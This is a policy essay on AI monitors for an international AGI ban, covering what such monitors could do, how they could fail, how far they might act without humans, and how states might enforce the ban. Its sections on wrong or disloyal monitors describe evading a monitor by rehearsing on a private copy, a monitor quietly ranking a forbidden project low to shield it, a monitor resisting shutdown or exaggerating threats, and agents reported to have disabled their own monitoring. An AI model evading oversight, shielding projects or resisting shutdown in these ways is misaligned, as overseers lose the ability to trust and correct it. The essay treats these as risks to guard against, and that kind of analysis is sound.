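The monitor may not need to be a superhuman general AI. Turchin's examples of strong but limited AI include systems that search huge databases for hidden connections, where the amount of data makes up for the program's lack of general intelligence. An agency like the US National Security Agency, which he describes as having about 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion, could supply the data and act on the results. Turchin also cites Alex Mennen's argument that an AI that doesn't improve itself is easier to align, partly because people can keep checking its goals.

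Turchin wants narrow AI to give one state dominance over its rivals and then to police AI research. He is much more convincing about the policing. One of his routes to dominance is a program that plays world politics like a board game, but he admits that a good enough model of the world is unlikely without AGI. A program that could win a nuclear war couldn't search for AI laboratories, so the victors would have to develop their AI police quickly. Only an advantage in gathering information would be directly useful for policing.

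He also accepts that the contradiction could return later. A world government that refused to adopt more advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, while one that adopted it would have to work out how to control it.

### Six tasks and the AI each one needs

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. The table lists six tasks and the least capable kind of AI that could plausibly do each.

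| Task | AI needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Searching satellite images | Narrow software | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Accounting for chips | Narrow software, with general models to read documents | Some chips appear in no record |
| Reviewing code | Today's general models | Unfamiliar methods are hard to judge |
| Sifting intelligence | Today's general models, with human analysts | States can plant evidence, and analysts seldom learn whether they were right |
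| Anticipating an unknown way to build AGI | Something stronger | An AI that could do this might be able to build AGI |
| Defeating a hostile state's defenses | Something stronger, unless another powerful state does most of the work | The target has AI too |

A program needs no information about AGI to search images for cooling towers or compare a chip factory's output with its supplies. General models would help by reading invoices, permits and customs forms in many languages. A superhuman AI might find a few more sites, but small sites would still leave few traces for it to find.

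Current models are strongest at code. Kinniment and colleagues at METR measure a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimization they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

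A reviewer that succeeds half the time would miss a lot, and models may do worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of how long a task models can complete with 80 percent success with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks models could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. At OpenAI's ratio, an estimate of ten hours would shrink to about 18 minutes.

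Even 18 minutes may be enough for a first screening, because checking one code change for an unapproved training method is a short task. The time limit would matter more in a long investigation, where a model might approve five harmless-looking changes over three months without noticing that they add up to a new method.

Today's models can translate and connect millions of intelligence documents, but there is less reason to trust them to judge whether a government is cheating than to trust them with programming or mathematics. Developers can train a model intensively on problems with answers that a computer can check, and intelligence work offers few of these. An analyst who concludes that a warehouse holds no computing cluster may never find out whether that was correct. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the measures that show progress speeding up mostly cover programming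 and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check tasks may not have seen the same gains. The American analysts who mistook Iraq's rocket tubes for centrifuge parts made an error of judgment that faster reading wouldn't have prevented.

If somebody found a way to build AGI with few chips and a technique unlike any in use, the monitor would have to recognize the importance of the work before the work succeeded. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train models to do, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In Epoch AI's test of independent discovery, no model matched the human method.

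When critics asked how a Nanny would recognize technology smarter than itself, Goertzel told them to imagine an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The analogy holds only while the monitor is far smarter than everyone it watches and any AI they use. A monitor that could list the undiscovered ways to build AGI could probably also use one to build it, and the list would be extremely valuable to a spy. A weaker monitor could instead look for results, such as unexplained improvements in a company's models. This would require less foresight, but the warning would come later.

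OpenAI's agents have already broken into companies' networks, so today's models can defeat some defenses. It would be far harder to find and disable every hidden computing cluster in a nuclear-armed state while that state's own AI repairs the damage. Turchin thinks narrow AI could give a superpower this kind of advantage, but nobody has tested the idea, and success on coding tasks is weak evidence for it.

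### Detecting a project and overpowering a state

The first four tasks in the table involve reading evidence. Most of the case for a superhuman monitor comes from the last task, and so from the assumption that the monitor will have to overcome governments that refuse to cooperate. Yudkowsky makes this assumption explicitly, arguing that the people trying to stop AGI face opponents on roughly their own level.

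If the US and China both wanted to stop AGI, they could send officials to switch off the chips at sites they controlled. This would be consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI can carry out a pivotal act, because the governments would do the enforcing and the AI would only help them decide where to look. He expects every known pivotal act to remain politically unacceptable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful, noting that extreme shared risks have led rival powers to cooperate on arms control before.

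Governments can also cooperate only partially. Scher and Thiergart design their verification methods for states that might sign an agreement and then spend billions of dollars subverting it. Against such a state, the monitor needs to be good at detecting deception, and its AI may have to be about as capable as that state's, though the monitor still wouldn't have to take control of anything.

A monitor that was not updated would quickly fall behind if AI development continued elsewhere. Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, new models would handle tasks about ten times as long as the monitor could after one year and about 100 times as long after two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.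 An agreement that stopped most development would slow this progress, and the monitor would only have to keep up with secret projects. A fairly weak monitor might therefore be adequate if the ban was already working, but it couldn't restore a ban that had failed.

It is also much safer for an AI to practice detecting AGI projects than to practice overpowering states. Inspectors could hide test clusters, plant forbidden code in a company's files and score the monitor on hundreds of attempts. Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the world's GPUs, because people would notice. An AI trained to overpower states would have to succeed in a situation very different from anything it had practiced, and its safety training would have to work there too.

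### How a monitor could be wrong or disloyal

A monitor might do well in ordinary tests and fail against somebody who has studied it. If it catches 99 percent of disguised training runs, an evader with a private copy could try 300 disguises and would have about a 95 percent chance of finding one that worked, assuming that each had an independent 1 percent chance of escaping detection. Keeping the monitor's model secret would make this harder. But rival states would want to inspect the model before trusting it, and an inspection thorough enough to reveal a hidden bias might also give them what they needed to rehearse evading it.

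Running more copies of the same monitoring model doesn't help much, because they would share its blind spots. An evader who found one blind spot could use it at every site in the world.

The monitor's computers are another target. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one reader suspected that a detector of rogue AI would be hackable, because it would need frequent software updates and so would have to run on computers that an intruder could reprogram. The intruder would only have to stop the detector from raising an alarm until the rogue AI had moved somewhere safe. Another reader, who knew about hardware security, replied that some systems are effectively impossible to hack because they run fixed code, have very few connections and use several separate computers that compare results.

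Both readers may be right about different parts of a monitor. Engineers could build a power meter or a network tap on those principles, but a model that reads code and documents has to process whatever outsiders have written. Keeping the original records from the simpler devices would at least let people recheck them if they suspected tampering with the model.

An uncompromised monitor might still have aims of its own. It could favor another AI with similar goals, or decide that a rogue project would make a better ally than the monitor's owners. If inspectors could visit only 200 suspicious sites, the monitor could protect a project by ranking it 300th, without telling an obvious lie.

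The monitor might also protect its own position. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with almost any goal would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that this applies mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, which the Nanny wouldn't face unless somebody got past its defenses and built a rival. But a monitor exists to deal with that case. Even without rivals, a system whose only goal was to catch violators would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't catch anyone afterward, and perhaps a reason to exaggerate the threat.

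Milder versions of this problem already occur. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that weakened safety monitoring during routine work. Testing might not reveal the worst versions. Yudkowsky expects some failures to appear only in highly capable systems, such as an AI deliberately behaving well to deceive its operators. If he is right, a weak monitor's good record would be poor evidence of how a much stronger successor would behave.

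### The exemption from its own ban

The draft treaty probably allows enough further training to adapt an existing model to review code, so a monitor built this way would need little special treatment. But a model that reviews code well is likely to be good at AI research too, so governments might have to guard the monitor as carefully as the models it was meant to control.

A superhuman monitor would need a much larger exemption. Its builders would probably have to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, develop new algorithms and employ some of the researchers the agreement was meant to keep out of such work. Their laboratory would be a good place to hide a forbidden project because it would have a legitimate reason to own the chips. Every major power would want its own people inside, and any of them could take secrets back to their government. Anyone who stole a copy of the finished monitor would have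 a superhuman AI without training one.

The exemption also weakens the case for building such a monitor. If engineers knew how to make a superhuman AI safe enough to police the world, they would have solved much of the problem that justified the ban, though careless builders who ignored the solution would still be a danger. Until engineers knew how to do this, the exempt project would be at least as dangerous as many of the projects it was supposed to prevent.

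### Proposed safeguards

#### Several independent monitors

Turchin suggests fully decentralizing the AI police to avoid a blind spot at its center, either by making everyone's activities visible to everyone else or by using a network of equals. In a less radical version, the US, China and a third party would each run a monitor built from a different model.

Multiple monitors would need a rule for handling disagreements. Suppose three fully independent monitors each miss 10 percent of violations and wrongly flag 1 percent of innocent sites.

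| Rule | Violations missed | Innocent sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 1% |
| Act if any of the three raises an alarm | 0.1% | About 3% |
| Act if at least two raise an alarm | 2.8% | 0.03% |

If any one monitor can trigger an investigation, a disloyal monitor will find it hard to conceal a project but can harass innocent sites with false alarms. Requiring alarms from two monitors prevents this, though two disloyal monitors could then protect a project together. The authority could act on one alarm when it only wants to ask questions, and require two for anything more serious. Both rules would work much less well if the models shared training data or design flaws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that combining checks poorly can create new vulnerabilities, for instance if each monitor needed its own access to a company's secrets.

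#### Limited goals

Goertzel would limit how far his proposed AI Nanny could change itself. With current models, limiting the monitor's task is easier. A monitor could check whether one file contains an unapproved training method, report the answer, and then lose all memory of the task. It would have little opportunity to plan anything, but it also couldn't notice patterns across files or sites. A person or another AI would have to connect the answers, and an AI doing this would need the memory and broad view that the first one lacked.

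#### An expiry date

The builders of Goertzel's Nanny couldn't enforce its 200-year term limit if it were stronger than everyone else, and a Nanny that misread its other instructions could also misread the one limiting its term. Goertzel admits that it might even misinterpret its instruction to stay open to the possibility that it is misinterpreting its instructions.

An expiry date works better for a monitor that people can still switch off. Governments could make its access to data lapse every year unless they renewed it, which would give them a regular chance to replace a model they no longer trusted. But inspectors would know each new model less well at first, and a patient cheater might wait until then to act.

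#### Human audit

Auditors could test the monitor by mixing staged violations into its real work. If the monitor caught all of 100 randomly chosen staged violations, the auditors could be about 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 3 percent of violations of that kind. They would learn much less if the monitor could tell staged violations from real ones, or if real cheaters used tricks the auditors hadn't thought of.

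Goertzel also thinks people should get some experience with a Nanny before giving it much power. That is sensible for a monitor whose reasoning human experts can follow and check. Auditing a much smarter one is risky because auditors would have to read its reports, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI far above human level could probably escape human control merely by producing output that people look at.

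## Reporting to humans or acting without them

Even a monitor that passes every audit will sometimes flag an innocent site, so its designers must decide what it may do before a person reviews the evidence. The table lists the main options.

| Design | What the AI may do | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | Pass on its evidence | Nothing |
| Report and recommend | Also propose a response | Nothing |
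| Take reversible steps | Suspend a chip's license to run, for example, while people review the case | The chips stay off until the suspension expires |
| Act unless vetoed | Announce a response and carry it out after a set time | The response goes ahead |
| Act alone | Choose a response and carry it out | The response goes ahead, and nobody had a chance to stop it |

Monitors that only report or recommend are detection-only, and the others are autonomous enforcers to some degree. The power to veto a monitor's actions does little good if the people who hold it can't use it in time. If a monitor raised 200 alarms at once and allowed an hour for vetoes, a team of five that split up the alarms would have 90 seconds for each.

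### The case for letting the monitor act

The main argument for letting the system act without humans is speed. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can exceed the treaty draft's training limit in three days, while the draft's procedure for getting inspectors into a site can take six. Daley points out that if other states discover a forbidden run only after its owner has trained and copied the model, they learn what happened but get no warning.

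A program also has no career, family or bank account, so a government can't bribe or threaten it as it might an official. It won't delay just because the suspect is an ally or an election is near. But people still maintain the program, supply its data and set its thresholds, and a government that wanted to corrupt it would bribe or threaten them instead.

Automatic enforcement could make a threat more credible. A state planning to cheat may doubt that foreign leaders would attack a data center in a nuclear-armed country. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a party can strengthen a threat by giving up its freedom to back down. If nobody could call off the response, the cheater would have less reason to hope for leniency.

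This works only if the monitor rarely punishes the innocent. In the earlier example, where a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if punished, the state has a reason to comply only if cheating raises its chance of punishment by more than 10 percentage points. A monitor that punished 50 percent of cheaters and 45 percent of innocent states would not deter anyone, however credible its threats.

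### The case for leaving the decision to people

Most evidence of a secret project has an innocent explanation, and people may know something that the monitor doesn't. For example, an official might know that a suspicious building is a classified radar station.

People can also notice that the monitor is malfunctioning. Suppose a faulty update raised its false-alarm rate from 1 to 10 percent. In a search of 20,000 sites, it would flag about 2,000 innocent ones instead of 200. Officials who found nothing at the first 30 flagged sites would probably stop and look for the fault. An enforcer acting alone could move against all 2,000 before anyone understood what had happened.

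If a person orders a wrongful attack, there is someone to question, dismiss or prosecute. If an autonomous system launches one, the developer, the operator and the governments that approved the system could each blame the others. Governments would also have to let a machine they didn't fully control act on their own territory. Many would refuse, and if they left the agreement, the system would cover less of the world.

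### How sure an enforcer would have to be

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm points to a real violation, *F* the cost of acting wrongly, and *M* the cost of missing a real project. If the authority acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*, because it makes a mistake only when the site is innocent. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *pM*. Acting is therefore justified when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

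If *M* is 50 times *F*, the bar is 1/51, or about 2 percent, so an enforcer could be justified, by its own figures, in acting on alarms that are nearly always false. In the earlier search for undeclared data centers, about 2 percent of alarms were correct, which is just above the bar. The enforcer there would act against about 200 innocent sites to stop four or five illicit ones.

The conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions, however. Doing nothing in that example costs 4.5 × 50*F*, or 225*F*, and acting against every flagged site costs about 200*F*. If the action failed to stop one real project in five, its cost would rise to 245*F* and the enforcer should leave all the sites alone. Nobody knows how many illicit sites exist, and if there were one instead of the assumed five, only about 0.4 percent of the alarms would be correct and the enforcer should again leave all the sites alone.

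The two costs are also hard to estimate in advance. *F* is small if the response is a one-day shutdown. A missile strike that could start a nuclear war might make *F* as large as *M*, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent. 200 wrongful strikes would probably do more than 200 times the damage of one, since governments would retaliate or leave the agreement long before the last.

Estimates of *M* depend on how dangerous AGI is. A government that expects extinction might set *M* at 1,000 times *F* and act on a 0.1 percent chance. One that considers the danger exaggerated might require near certainty before acting. Daley describes the same difficulty in nuclear arms control, where instruments reduced uncertainty but politicians decided how much risk to tolerate. A council can debate how much to tolerate in each case, but the designers of an autonomous enforcer have to decide before the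 first alarm.

### How inspecting first changes the answer

The rule so far allows only two choices, acting or doing nothing. Suppose the authority can also send inspectors, who always discover the truth. Inspecting causes a loss of *C*, and there is a chance *d* that a real project finishes before the inspectors do. The expected loss from inspecting is then *C* + *pdM*. Inspecting is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *C* / ((1 − *d*)*M*), and better than acting at once when *p* is below (*F* − *C*) / (*F* + *dM*).

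The table assumes that *M* is 50 times *F* and that an inspection costs 2 percent of *F*.

| Chance that a real project finishes first | Inspect if *p* is above | Act without inspecting if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 98% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 49% |
| 5% | 0.04% | 28% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.08% | 4% |
| 100% | Never | 2% |

Even if inspecting first carries a 5 percent risk of acting too late, the option to inspect raises the probability needed to justify immediate action from 2 to 28 percent. In the example with about 200 innocent sites, inspecting every flagged site would lead to a loss of about 15*F*, compared with 200*F* for acting against them all.

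The time available to stop a forbidden training run depends on the size of the cluster. Suppose an alarm comes at a random point in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors need six days to respond. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would need ten months for the whole run, so the chance that it finishes before they respond is about 2 percent. For 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 29 days, the chance is about 20 percent. A cluster of 10,000 would finish the whole run in about three days, so inspectors would always be too late.

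But a training run can break the limit without producing a dangerous model, and 10,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years to reach the loosest limit in any of the proposals. Inspectors who missed the end of the first illegal run could still arrive well before a catastrophe, unless the project started from a stolen model or had much better algorithms. The clearest cases with no time to inspect are those in which a project is close to building a dangerous model, an owner is about to distribute copies of one, or the host government refuses to let inspectors in.

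At declared sites, suspending the chips can give people time to review a case. Suspending 10,000 H100s for a day wastes about $170,000 of their value, assuming the 2025 price and a five-year working life, plus whatever work they would have done. A monitor that suspended chips immediately, with people reviewing the case within a day, would have most of the speed of an autonomous enforcer, and its mistakes would do a small fraction of the harm of a wrongful attack. This seems to be the best use of limited autonomy.

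Suspending chips' licenses also has drawbacks. A shutdown could interrupt a hospital's software and cause harm that turning the chips back on wouldn't undo. Anyone who took over the suspension system could disable a rival's AI industry. The chips in a secret data center would probably have no license to suspend.

### Automated warnings and penalties that went wrong

#### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

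On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to advise his superiors, because a missile from the US would take about half an hour to arrive. He reported a malfunction because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

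Petrov's job was to report, not to launch, and Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even if he had reported that the attack was real. Still, a system that acted on the satellite signal alone would have started a nuclear war. Petrov drew on his knowledge of strategy, a check against radar, and his doubts about the equipment. Engineers could have programmed in the radar check, but they could have programmed in his doubts only if they had foreseen this kind of fault.

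Human judgment can also make things worse. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending toward the ship.

#### Deference to automated advice

Keeping a person in charge helps less if that person just accepts the machine's answer. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them to events and was very reliable but not perfect, while others had only the instruments. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it on the same events.

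Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

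An analyst who sees the monitor's verdict first is not an independent check on it. The authority could ask analysts to record their own judgment before they see the monitor's, though this takes longer and may be impossible when the monitor has read a million documents. People may also trust the monitor too little and dismiss a real alarm after too many false ones.

#### Michigan's fraud accusations

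Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, in many cases without any employee looking at the evidence. MiDAS looked for differences between employers' and claimants' records and sent the claimants questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and could take both from wages and tax refunds.

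State officials later reviewed the accusations. They found that 85 percent of 40,195 accusations the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. In total, the state had made about 44,000 false accusations in under two years.

The error rate may have been lower in the cases employees handled only because those cases were easier. The 44 percent error rate in those cases also shows that a nominal human role can achieve little. Michigan's system resembled a monitor that acts unless vetoed, because the accused could object, but many didn't know they could.

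An enforcer that treated missing an AGI project as 50 times as bad as acting wrongly would act on any accusation with more than about a 2 percent chance of being correct. About 15 percent of the accusations that MiDAS made alone were correct, which would be an excellent record by that standard, at more than seven times the threshold.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

In November 2026 the US and China moved toward ruling out the most autonomous designs, at least for military force. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The best available account, the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), quotes Bessent but no joint text.

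Bessent's wording leaves the agreement's scope unclear. At one point he says it covers "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and at another he says it forbids autonomy only "for major military actions". He called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". The commitment therefore seems to apply to military AI in general, not only to AI that far exceeds human ability.

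Either wording would bar an AI from bombing a data center on its own. It is less clear whether the agreement covers cyber sabotage, which a government might not call a major military action. It probably doesn't cover a civilian agency that suspends chip licenses. Bessent's account also doesn't explain what "involved" means. It could mean that a person must approve each strike, or only that a person has a few minutes to veto it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the commitment will work.

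Biden and Xi had made an earlier commitment that was narrower but clearer. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes a White House statement affirming "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, says the agreement took a year of grinding diplomacy.

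Human control of weapons also fits existing American policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum that requires national security AI to be controllable and to preserve clear lines of accountability. But neither the memorandum nor Bessent's account of the summit mentions limits on AGI development or a system to monitor it. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the day before Bessent spoke, suggests that the two leaders are far from a broader agreement.

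### Turning an alarm into an accusation

If people are to decide how to respond to an alarm, they need a way to find out what caused it. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A record could fail a check because someone cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or because the checking software misjudged an unusual case, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

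Repeated checks help to separate these causes. Suppose harmless faults spoil one record in 10,000, and inspectors find three bad records among 1,000 from the same server. The chance of harmless faults spoiling at least three records in a sample that size is about 1 in 6,500, so in a data center with 100,000 servers, about 15 would show this pattern by chance. The server might also have a defective chip that keeps making errors. Inspectors would need to take fresh samples from that server, then replace the chip and see whether the errors stop.

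Cankaya leaves open the steps of the joint investigation that is supposed to settle such cases, and asks specialists what it could borrow from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Daley suggests some of the missing parts. Together, their proposals could work roughly like this:

1. **Repeat the check.** Several independent computers examine the original data again. If they all pass it, the fault was probably in the first check.
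2. **Widen the sample.** The records can link each job to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran. Inspectors ask for other jobs from the same machines and hours.
3. **Visit the site.** Inspectors get managed access, which means that they can examine what bears on the alarm while the host shields unrelated secrets.
4. **Make a finding.** A body that both sides accept decides whether the cause was a fault or a violation.
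5. **Apply the agreed consequence.** Daley proposes settling beforehand what counts as a significant breach and how the response should escalate. Early penalties could include tighter inspection or the loss of access to the other side's markets.

Each step needs a deadline and a penalty for missing it, or a cheater could use the procedure to stall. The suspected machines could stay suspended in the meantime, which would keep a guilty owner from finishing the run and give innocent owners a reason to want a quick answer.

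Choosing who judges the evidence may be the hardest part. Daley argues that no technical protocol can settle whom rival governments will trust to interpret ambiguous evidence. To test claims about how states might evade detection, Daley suggests a panel that both sides trust, which would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. A similar panel could rule on alarms. Under the treaty draft, the council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

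## The power needed to stop a project once it is found

Even if everyone accepts that an alarm is genuine, somebody still has to stop the project. A court order and a few police officers will usually be enough if the owner is a company in the enforcer's own country, but the measures available against a nuclear-armed government are either weak or very dangerous.

### From refusing chips to bombing data centers

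The table starts with the mildest measures. The delays are rough judgments, based partly on what happened to nuclear programs.

| Measure | What the enforcer must control | Whom it works against | Likely delay | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips | Chip factories and exports | Projects that still need to buy chips | Years for a newcomer, little for the owner of a large stock | Smuggling, a domestic chip industry |
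| Remote shutdown | The chips' licenses or firmware | Owners who can't remove the lock | Until the owner removes the lock or finds other chips | Refusal to buy chips with locks |
| Prosecution | Police and courts where the staff and machines are | Companies and individuals | Permanent if the police reach both | Moving abroad |
| Sanctions | Markets, banks and supplies that the target needs | Small states that depend on trade | Uncertain, and slow to begin | Evasion, counter-sanctions |
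| Sabotage of software or power | Secret access to the site or its suppliers | Any project at a known site | Days to a year or two | Better defenses, sabotage in return |
| Destruction | The site's location and weapons that can reach it | States that can't hit back hard | Months to years | Dispersal, deeper bunkers, war |

Denying a project chips works best before it has any. MIRI argues that a country without many chips couldn't train a frontier model in a reasonable time or run existing ones at a competitive cost. Members of the coalition MIRI proposes would also ban imports of AI services from such countries, so a project there would earn less abroad.

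Refusing to sell chips may not work for long against a large country. The US does not let China buy chips better than Nvidia's second-tier H200, and on November 16, 2026, it tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the report carried by AsiaOne that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If it catches up, refusing to sell it chips will no longer stop its projects.

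A remote switch could stop a known cluster in minutes if the owner couldn't remove it, but buyers are wary of such switches. In July 2025, after members of the US Congress proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

Prosecution does little to stop a project in a hostile country. In 2014 the US indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. The threat of arrest might still discourage a researcher who wanted to travel or come home.

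Sanctions have a mixed record. They helped persuade Iran to accept limits on uranium enrichment in 2015, almost a decade after the UN first imposed them, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Sanctions between the US and China hurt both countries. After the US extended its export controls in the fall of 2025, China announced sweeping restrictions on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Three weeks later, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures.

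Sabotage can be quick and deniable. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the US and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them within months. An AI project could recover even faster from a power cut, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and would lose only the work since the last copy. Quietly corrupting the training would do more damage, because the owner might lose an entire three-month run if they noticed only at the end.

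Destroying a site has often only delayed the project. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret enrichment program that inspectors missed for a decade. In June 2025 the US bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

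Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents at 20 hidden sites, and an attacker destroys 15 of the sites. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest limit in any of the proposals, would take a little over three years instead of ten months. But if better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed to a third each year, the five surviving sites could do the work of the original 20 after about 15 months. If the state had already finished the model and copied it elsewhere, the attack would achieve almost nothing.

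### Why a nuclear-armed state is different

A company depends on others for its electricity, its chips and its protection from arrest. A major power can supply all of these itself. It can run a cluster from a military power plant, have its engineers try to break the locks on the chips, and refuse to extradite anyone. Sanctions and a refusal to sell it chips might slow it down, but neither would stop a project that already had its hardware.

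That leaves sabotage and destruction, and the target can retaliate against both. In 1994 the US considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site. North Korea had no proven nuclear weapon then, but it had enough artillery near Seoul to kill many people, and the US negotiated instead. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, and no country has bombed its nuclear program since.

Suppose a strike would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by *r* and raise the chance of nuclear war by *q*, and that the catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as the war. Ignoring other costs, the strike is worthwhile only if:

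*r* > *q* / *k*

If an AGI catastrophe would be five times as bad as a nuclear war, a strike that carries a 10 percent risk of nuclear war is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. Bombing one of 20 hidden sites might not do that. Leaders who expected AGI to cause extinction would judge the catastrophe to be far more than five times as bad, and might attack even with little hope of success. This would make their threats more credible and more frightening.

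### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state rushes to build superintelligence, it will either lose control of the AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps become strong enough to dominate every other country. Its rivals lose either way, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that understands this has less reason to start. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think data centers are easy enough to sabotage that MAIM already describes relations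 between the leading AI powers.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends three ways to keep Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) stable. It says states should tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build AI data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Under MAIM, each state could use its own AI monitor as an intelligence tool to watch the others, without having to agree on a shared one.

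#### Unclear red lines

AI improves in many small steps, and it isn't obvious which of them should trigger sabotage, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues class defining thresholds and signaling intent as "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and tend to produce new difficulties with each attempted solution. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a "tame" technical problem, one with clear criteria for success.

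A state would need to set its red line early enough to prevent a finished superintelligence, but not so early that it threatened sabotage over ordinary research. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent soon would be tempted to attack early. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advanced AI might threaten a state's ability to retaliate by locating its nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers.

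#### Hidden and dispersed projects

A saboteur has to know where the project is, and a state might manage to hide as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents. The best counterargument is that a serious bid for dominance would probably need far more compute than that, and that the largest data centers are impossible to hide, so rivals could threaten to attack those and worry less about the rest. This argument weakens as dangerous models come to need less compute, and it doesn't cover a project that starts from a stolen model.

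#### Escalation

Defenders of MAIM can answer that covert sabotage is much less provocative than a missile, and that placing data centers far from cities would reduce deaths from a missile strike. But covert sabotage can be too subtle to work as a warning. The Meta training run described earlier used about 16,000 chips and had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day without any attack. Engineers might not notice a few more caused by sabotage. They might also mistake a bad week of ordinary faults for an attack, and their government might retaliate.

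#### Making failure costly

Sabotage may also fail to discourage a state from trying. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes a forbidden action fail, from deterrence by punishment, which penalizes the offender. Suppose a state spends 1 unit on an attempt to build superintelligence, values success at 10 units, and faces sabotage that stops 80 percent of attempts. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit, so the state still has reason to try. If every failed attempt also brought a penalty of 5 units, the state would expect to lose 3 units. Sabotage that only delays a project deters even less, since the state can repair the damage and continue.

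In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI examined how the scheme would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. The draft treaty he later wrote with Aaron Scher and others supplies much of what MAIM lacks.

### An agreement backed by force

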